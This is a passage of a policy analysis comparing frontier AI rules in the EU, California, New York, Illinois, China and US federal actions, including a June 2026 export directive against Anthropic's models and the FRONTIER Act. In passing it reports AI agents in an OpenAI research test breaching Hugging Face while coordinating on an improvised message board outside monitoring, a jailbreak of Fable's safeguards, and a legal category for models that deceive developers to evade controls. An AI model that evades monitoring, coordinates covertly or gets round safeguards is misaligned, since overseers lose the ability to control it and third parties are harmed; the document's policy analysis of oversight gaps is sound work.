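The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There was no public sign by early December that it had used any of these powers.

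Officials' power to demand information could extend to a company's training records, but they first need a reason to ask for them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole life. On a literal reading, a company could retrain such a model now and still have until August 2027 to comply.

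### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so giving a checkpoint to METR for testing would not count.

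A large developer must also review its safety framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The developer's framework must also explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally".

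The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", "material modification" or "extensively internally". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, pointed out the missing definition for changes to frameworks. For changes to models, the developer sets the threshold itself, because its framework must describe how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The state can penalise the developer for breaking its own rule, but that is difficult if the rule is vague.

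It is slightly surprising that SB 53 does not use the definition of a substantial modification from California's 2024 law on training-data transparency. That law defines it as a new version or other update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 does require an annual review of definitions, first due by January 2027, but only of the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

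Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to cases that cause harm. Three of the four kinds in the final text require harm such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, so any duty to report it would probably depend on the fourth kind.

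Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. The Act gives no agency a specific power to inspect training records or test a model. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

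### What Carnegie found

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a more favourable study of SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the science is unsettled. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

More than a year after the governor signed the law, the study still treats several basic matters as choices for California, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

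Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI. This gives the group unusual practical knowledge, but some of them now work for the bodies they wrote about.

The text of the Act supports the critics on verification. It gives officials documents and protects employees who report problems, but it gives officials no routine way to check those documents against what happened in training. A company's summary of an internal risk assessment might be accurate but omit the one reward change that mattered, and the office would be unlikely to notice.

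### New York, Illinois and China

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie study. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A developer that is slow to recognise an incident, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face breach, can therefore report it later. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, her office said it would also create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

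The audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 could correct one weakness in California's law, because an auditor might ask to see the changes that a company decided were not substantial. Auditors who read only a company's published reports will learn little about the changes it left out.

Despite these similarities, the laws do not share a common standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that countries and US states still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover. A company could decide that the same change was material in one place and routine in another.

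China's *Interim Measures* for generative AI (2023) apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, to which the *Interim Measures* refer, they must update the filing within ten working days of a change to the registered details. These include the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of it. A model change that doesn't alter the registered details may not require an update.

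### One change under every regime

Suppose a large developer releases a model in September 2026 after training it with 3 × 10^26 operations. In December the developer adds a reinforcement-learning stage that uses 2% as much computing power as the original training, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises from 30% to 50%. The developer wants to release the new version.

EU law still treats the new version as the same model, so the developer doesn't notify the Commission again. But attacks on computer systems are one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, and the developer could hardly call such a large rise immaterial. So it has to complete a full assessment and update its report before release. The new version might still count as similarly safe for biological weapons, but not for hacking.

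If another company added the same training stage to a downloadable copy of the model, 2% would be far below the one-third guideline. That company would most likely have no duties as a model provider, even though its copy would gain the same skill.

In California, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report if a model is "substantially modified" under the developer's own framework. One company might count any rise of ten percentage points on a hacking test as a substantial modification. Another might require the model to reach a new level of danger, and conclude that a score of 50% is still within the old one. The second company might publish nothing under SB 53, although the training-data law would probably still require it to document the data used to train the new version.

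New York's law would not yet apply to a release in December 2026. Once it takes effect, it should lead to a similar outcome to California's law wherever the two texts match. China's rules would apply only if the company offered the model to the public there.

### The same change kept inside the company

If the developer keeps the new version for its own staff to write code and run experiments, it must still assess risks under EU law. The duty continues because an earlier version is already on the market, and the Commission counts later development as part of the same model. However, the requirement to finish the report before release no longer applies, so the developer only has to act within a reasonable time.

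These duties may not apply to a research model that the company never releases, because the Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission does treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Using the model to run customer service would probably qualify, but a security experiment probably would not. It's therefore doubtful that these duties would have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

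In California, the company would not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not deployed the new version. It would send the state a summary of any internal risk assessment on its next scheduled date. If summaries were due every three months, a company that worked as fast as the K2 Team could complete more than six rounds of post-training between them. China's *Interim Measures* would not apply, since they exclude technology that the developer doesn't offer to the public.

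| Regime | The company releases the changed model | The company only uses it internally |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Full assessment and updated report before release | An update within a reasonable time if an earlier version is on the market; probably nothing for a pure research model |
| California | Public report if the company considers the model substantially modified | Confidential summary of any risk assessment, usually every three months |
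| New York, from 2027 | Probably much as in California | Probably much as in California |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An audit might check the company's decision | Depends on how much of the company's internal use the audit covers |
| China | Updated filing if the registered details change and the public in China can use the model | Nothing under the *Interim Measures* |

### Models that keep learning after release

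All these rules are easier to apply when someone deliberately makes a change on a specific date. A model that learns continually would instead alter its own weights as people used it. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could do this, though the coding company Cursor already updated one of its models several times a day. He accepts that continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than better memory.

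If it does arrive, the computing power used before release would be a worse guide to what a model can do, and regulators would learn less from testing a model before release. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that gradually picks up dangerous skills in a university laboratory or a pharmaceutical company without anyone intending it. Each user might end up with a different model, and a developer with a million users could hardly report on each one.

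Responsibility would also be harder to assign. In another of his examples, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but may have been unable to recognise it, and the developer, who understands the model best, no longer controls it. Rules that regulate the developer instead of each model would face the same problem, because the developer's conduct during development would explain less of what happened later.

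The EU's rules for models could partly cover a model that keeps learning after release. Developers who have signed the Code must monitor their models after release and update a report when capabilities change materially, even if they didn't intend the change. But the strict deadline applies to deliberate changes, and it is unclear who "modifies" a model that learns from a customer. No single user would come close to using a third of the computing power used to train the original model. In California, a company would have to decide when a model that changes every day becomes a substantially modified version.

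The high-risk rules partly address this by letting a provider describe in advance how a system will learn. Changes that fit the description are not substantial modifications, but the provider has to predict and track them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Regulators could monitor individual copies instead, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this would raise privacy concerns, since a copy's changes would reflect what its user had done.

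### Changes that no law reaches

The clearest gap is that none of these laws requires a developer to report the experiments done before a large training run, even though they shape the model. The EU receives an estimate of the run's computing power around the time it starts, and American states receive nothing specific to that run.

No law requires developers to give separate notice when, during training, they change the data mix or reward signal or restart from an earlier checkpoint. In the EU, the report before release may describe such a change in general terms, and the Commission can ask for more information. If the developer abandons the model or keeps it for research, there may never be a report. The model rules mostly don't apply to fine-tuning by other companies, however dangerous the result, unless it uses a great deal of computing power.

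Current rules only partly cover changes to the development process. Signatories of the Code must reassess their frameworks if they plan to develop models in a materially different way that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. But a company that has an existing model write more of its training code each month might never make a single change large enough to require a reassessment.

Reporting duties also do not cover faults that the developer has not noticed. Under the Code, a Model Report should cover whether a model's reasoning has become harder for people to read, if this affects the safeguards. That would be a good place to disclose errors like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of these laws expressly requires a developer to search its reward code for such errors.

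## The record of executive review in the United States

Congress has passed no law dedicated to the safety of frontier models, so presidents and federal agencies have had to rely on older laws or ask companies to cooperate when they wanted to examine these models. They have made five main attempts since October 2023, and each one tests how much review the executive can carry out without such a law.

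### The 2023 order and the quarterly rule

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which was published in the Federal Register. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

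Until the department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A company building a separate biology model would therefore have had to report even a fairly small training run. If it had instead added the same sequences to a general model halfway through pre-training, as a minor share of the data, only the higher threshold would have applied.

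The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the military. The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. Biden's order used only the power to demand reports, and the department had to justify its questions on defence grounds. In its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, September 2024), the department argued that makers of aircraft and missile launchers were building AI into their products, so officials needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether a hostile state could disable them, and whether an enemy could use them to develop weapons. This reasoning fits hacking and biological weapons well, but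 it would have been hard to apply to a chatbot that flatters its users.

The department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. The September proposal would have made this reporting quarterly. Companies above the threshold would have told the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, about their large models and their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

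Companies would also have had to report "additions, updates, or changes" to what they had told the bureau. This is the closest the federal government has come to requiring notice of development changes, but the schedule was slow. If engineers had changed a reward signal on the first day of a quarter, the bureau might have heard nothing for three months and then waited another month for details. It is also doubtful that a new reward signal would have counted, because the basic notice covered only the existence of a large model or computing cluster, and companies would have had to report more only if the bureau asked.

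An agency can at least adjust a rule like this quickly. The order set a network speed threshold of 100 gigabits per second for reportable computing clusters, and less than a year later the proposal raised it to 300, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued another order, reproduced by Counsel Stack, that described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal. Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump could end it without a vote in Congress because Congress had never voted to require the reports. The department had promised to keep companies' reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the survey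 led any official to question a training run.

### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing has lasted longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

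By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements, a respectable pace given that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had about 2.7 release days a month in the year to November 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one model may go through several evaluations and some evaluations take place after release.

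CAISI gets better access to models than customers do. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Some of the models officials had seen were still unreleased in May 2026.

The agreements are a weaker tool for reviewing changes. CAISI tests the model a company gives it, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. NIST's announcement does not mention training data or reward code, or describe comparisons with earlier checkpoints. It also does not identify the models behind the figure of 40 or report what any developer changed as a result. CAISI depends on companies' consent, and a company that disliked a finding could release its model anyway.

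### The order of June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws made officials want a more formal process. According to Tech Policy Press, some publicly compared their idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory. By May, the draft made vetting voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model.

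Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June allows 30 days. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that Sacks called the difference a "game changer" because companies could fit 30 days alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch.

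The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may voluntarily give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order gives the government no power of approval, and this part of it may not be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model.

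Sacks added that the process was for models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not for incremental versions. This keeps the workload down, but gradual improvements could escape review, as they could under the EU's "similarly safe" test. A model can also change during the review, and the order does not require a company to release the same checkpoint that officials examined.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the power given to the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while cleared officials keep the final decision. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes several people in the security industry who expect customers,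 especially government agencies, to start treating participation in the voluntary process as a requirement.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, Semafor reported, and went over it with companies on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, The Next Web reported, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final version. The companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

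Most of the public information about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to companies knowing when they were making a new frontier model. That would give a company little help in deciding whether an old model counts as new when it has just added a training stage.

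The order covers models "under development", but at the August meeting officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. That timing makes sense for a test of hacking ability, because an early checkpoint may be much less capable than the finished model. But officials then see the combined result of many changes, when launch is near and retraining would be expensive.

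There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of attack skills could help criminals improve their own systems. It adds that secrecy about the entire process prevents customers, researchers and smaller developers from judging whether the government treats companies consistently. The arguments for hiding attack tests do not obviously apply to the rest of the framework, because publishing which office conducts a review, and whether a company must resubmit a model after changing it, would help an attacker very little.

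The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It also contained no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm, although AI agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before officials finished it. It is unclear how many models officials have reviewed under it, or whether any review has led to a change.

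### Eighteen days of export controls

The government took much stronger action before the framework was ready. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The two were the same model with different safeguards, like their 5.1 successors. According to The Indian Express, Fable sent risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos was for a small group of security experts and infrastructure providers.

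At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered the company's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

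Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted largely of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

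The company also said it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before the launch. They had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. This earlier review did not protect the company from a sudden reversal. From the government's side, the episode also shows how easily testing before release can miss something.

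Officials had some good arguments for acting. Because the two versions share a model, someone who got past Fable's safeguards might reach hacking abilities that Anthropic intended only for vetted users. Anthropic had reported that the earlier Mythos Preview could find severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also accepted that perfect protection against jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. If officials believed that foreign attackers were about to use one, they could hardly have spent months writing a rule, and a detailed public explanation might have spread the jailbreak further.

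On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak, since a weakness that other companies' models share is a poor reason to withdraw only one company's model. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing business and preparing to go public. Officials may have had information they could not disclose.

The lack of reasons also made it hard to rule out other motives. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted that the military not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and Geo News (2026) reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that giving the government a say in who gets early access could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with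 the administration. There is no public proof that this happened in June. A written finding that identified the danger and compared Fable with its competitors would have made the suspicion easier to answer.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown that "appropriate safeguards" allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but access to it depended on vetting its users, whereas Fable was open to the public and depended on its filters. Releasing Mythos first therefore fits a concern about who was using the model. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The part of Lutnick's letter that Geo News quotes does not identify the safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic had changed something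 or the government had changed its mind.

The department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, as Dasgupta (2026) writes in the legal news service Law360. These rules restrict exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which helps explain why the directive extended to Anthropic's staff. But Fable's customers send questions to a computer that Anthropic controls, and the weights stay there. It is debatable whether receiving an answer counts as importing the model, although an answer containing working attack code could itself be sensitive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether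 they need to check users' nationality.

The directive is also in tension with the order that Trump had signed ten days earlier. That order bars anyone from using its section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers alone, so the directive probably did not violate it. But Anthropic could not offer Mythos 5 to anyone until the government consented, the only clear case of approval in the federal record. The controls ended after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on them, so the legal questions remain open. A bill in Congress would limit the executive's emergency powers. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the power comes from a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

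### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not break into technical systems.
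2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal staff and the auditor.

The accord is unusual among federal actions because it refers to training. If OpenAI had already been following it in the summer, the internal team should have noticed that no monitor was reading agents' reasoning during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. An auditor might also look for grading code that has access to a model's reasoning, although the accord does not mention this. Some companies already host embedded evaluators, who could do some of this work.

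But the accord contains no new legal requirement and no penalty. It also names no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. According to the text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

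The administration's AI task force set the first deadlines on 3 December, when it met the accord's signatories. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that missed every deadline would not be fined, although it would be embarrassed.

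### Speed, reasons and the stage of review

| Action | Speed | Legal basis | Reasons given | Stage reached | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and reporting rule | Survey after 88 days, proposed rule after 317 | Defense Production Act | Detailed and public, with a month for comments | Current and planned training | Less than 15 months |
| CAISI's agreements | About two evaluations a month | Companies' consent | General aims | Models before and after release | Since August 2024, with renegotiation |
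| June 2026 order | Framework finished in 60 days | Presidential order and companies' consent | Public order, secret benchmark and framework | Mostly models close to release | Still in force, but a president can revoke it |
| June 2026 export controls | Access ended the same day | Export Administration Regulations | No specific details, by Anthropic's account | Released models | 18 days |
| White House accord | First deadlines set after 65 days | None | A short public text | Training and deployment, with companies checking themselves | First milestones due on 31 December |

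The Commerce Department spent more than ten months preparing its reporting rule and explained it at length, but a new president ended the effort before the rule took effect. The fastest action was a single letter from the department that took Fable 5 away from every customer, and it came with the least explanation. A regulator will sometimes need to act that fast, but it could still send the company its evidence at once and publish what it safely can within a few days.

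CAISI's voluntary agreements have outlasted both of the compulsory measures, perhaps because they suit the companies as well as the government. Developers get expert testing and a single point of contact without giving up control over their releases, and they could withdraw as soon as that changed.

Nearly all of these actions dealt with finished models. The 2023 order is the main exception, since it required companies to provide information about training they had planned but not begun. The accord also covers training, but the companies and the auditors they hire do the checking.

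The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach shows how much these measures leave out. OpenAI did not intend to release it, so the 30-day pre-release review would never have begun. CAISI could have tested it only if OpenAI had offered it. If Biden's reporting rule had survived and the training run had been large enough, officials might have learned that the run existed, but not that agents were using an improvised message board. An auditor under the accord would have been more likely to find that out, but would have reported to OpenAI's board, and the accord would not have required the board to tell the government.

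## The line between legislative and executive oversight

Congress could fill many of these gaps with a statute, but it moves slowly. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill that up to eight House committees would have had to consider. They split it up, and eleven of the pieces cleared the Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 17 September none had reached the House floor. In the same period, a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to withdraw its best public model, and the department then reversed its position.

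Agencies can act within days only when they issue orders under a power that a statute has already given them. Writing a rule can take them years. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives the example of a US air-quality standard, where officials spent three years and processed 700,000 public comments to change one number. Lawmakers can set limits without such a grant of power, but they may set them too late. How much power Congress can grant agencies, and how it can keep control afterwards, depends on a few Supreme Court doctrines.

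### What Congress can hand over

Congress can delegate the details of a law to an agency if the statute contains a principle to guide the agency's choices. This test is easy to pass, and Caputo notes that the Supreme Court declined in 2025 to revive a stricter version. A law directing an agency to require notice of training changes that could materially raise the risk of a catastrophe would almost certainly pass.

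The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. When an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance, courts expect Congress to have granted that power clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use an older part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. An agency that tried to license training runs under a general law on defence production or trade would probably meet the same objection. Biden's reporting rule was less open to it, since the rule only required developers to provide information.

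Before *Loper Bright* (2024), courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. Now judges choose the best reading themselves. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and a court then checks that the agency stayed within that authority. If a statute requires notice of any "significant" change to a model but doesn't authorize an agency to define "significant", a judge will have the final say on what it means.

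Many statutes that gave power to an agency also let one house of Congress cancel the agency's decisions by a simple vote. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), after the House cancelled the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress can still overturn a rule with a joint resolution, which follows that route, but a president will usually veto a resolution against his own agency's rule.

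Congress also cannot easily create a regulator that the president does not control. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. They relied on the commission's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue on behalf of the United States. A regulator of frontier models would probably have at least some of these powers. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share.

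According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require the Senate to confirm officials, prescribe procedures, or require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. It can also take powers back, though Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto such a bill, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A power over AI models may therefore be close to permanent once Congress grants it, unless the statute sets an end date.

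### The FRONTIER Act's definition of a change

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their safety rules for frontier models on 23 July as a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department.

Like SB 53, the bill requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this term, which SB 53 does not, as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are a new option for customers to fine-tune the model, the release of its weights, and a new feature.

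In the earlier example, an extra training stage raises a model's success rate on hacking tasks from 30% to 50%. The model is more dangerous, but customers use it through the same product on the same terms. Read literally, the definition does not cover this training stage, because the deployment is the same. For the same reason, it would not cover a new reward signal like the one in the GPT-4o update.

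The developer might not win that argument. The bill's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", and the word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves substantial modifications. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also uses "substantial modification" for all the later training that counts towards the threshold. A regulator could argue that improved hacking ability is a "new feature", or that the retrained version is a "new" model, a term the bill does not define.

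Even so, a pure training change probably falls outside the current definition. A court would normally give the term its defined meaning. The drafters also knew how to describe a training change, since their section on emergency orders lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging among the ways to modify a model's weights. Changing the definition to "how such model is trained or deployed" would make clear that it covers training changes.

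This gap is more serious because the FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on the disclosure of catastrophic risks, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. In California, a developer may have to report a training change if the change is substantial under its own framework. The bill could remove that duty, and its public reporting rules would not clearly replace it.

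### Criteria within 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to issue criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. The criteria could, for example, set how large a new feature has to be. But the bill requires the Under Secretary to apply its definition, and criteria that covered new reward signals might go beyond it. A company could sue, and after *Loper Bright* the judge would not have to accept the Under Secretary's view of what "deployed" means. The bill's explicit instruction to write criteria would help the government, but mainly on questions of degree.

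The deadline would also be hard to meet, because the Under Secretary would first have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. The Commerce Department took far longer than the deadline allows just to propose its quarterly reporting rule.

The bill gives the Under Secretary less freedom over which models are covered. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but cannot lower them. Raising them would exempt companies whose models have become ordinary. But if better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when setting the thresholds, which is slightly odd because such advances are usually a reason to lower them.

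The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly dismiss an official whom a department head appointed. The president can dismiss the Secretary, so the Under Secretary, who would write the criteria, would have little independence either way. Senate confirmation would at least let senators ask a nominee whether training changes should count.

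### Private verifiers with a government licence

The bill's private verifiers come closer to reviewing training. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years must hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier can ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It judges whether the company's safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot hold back an unfavourable one.

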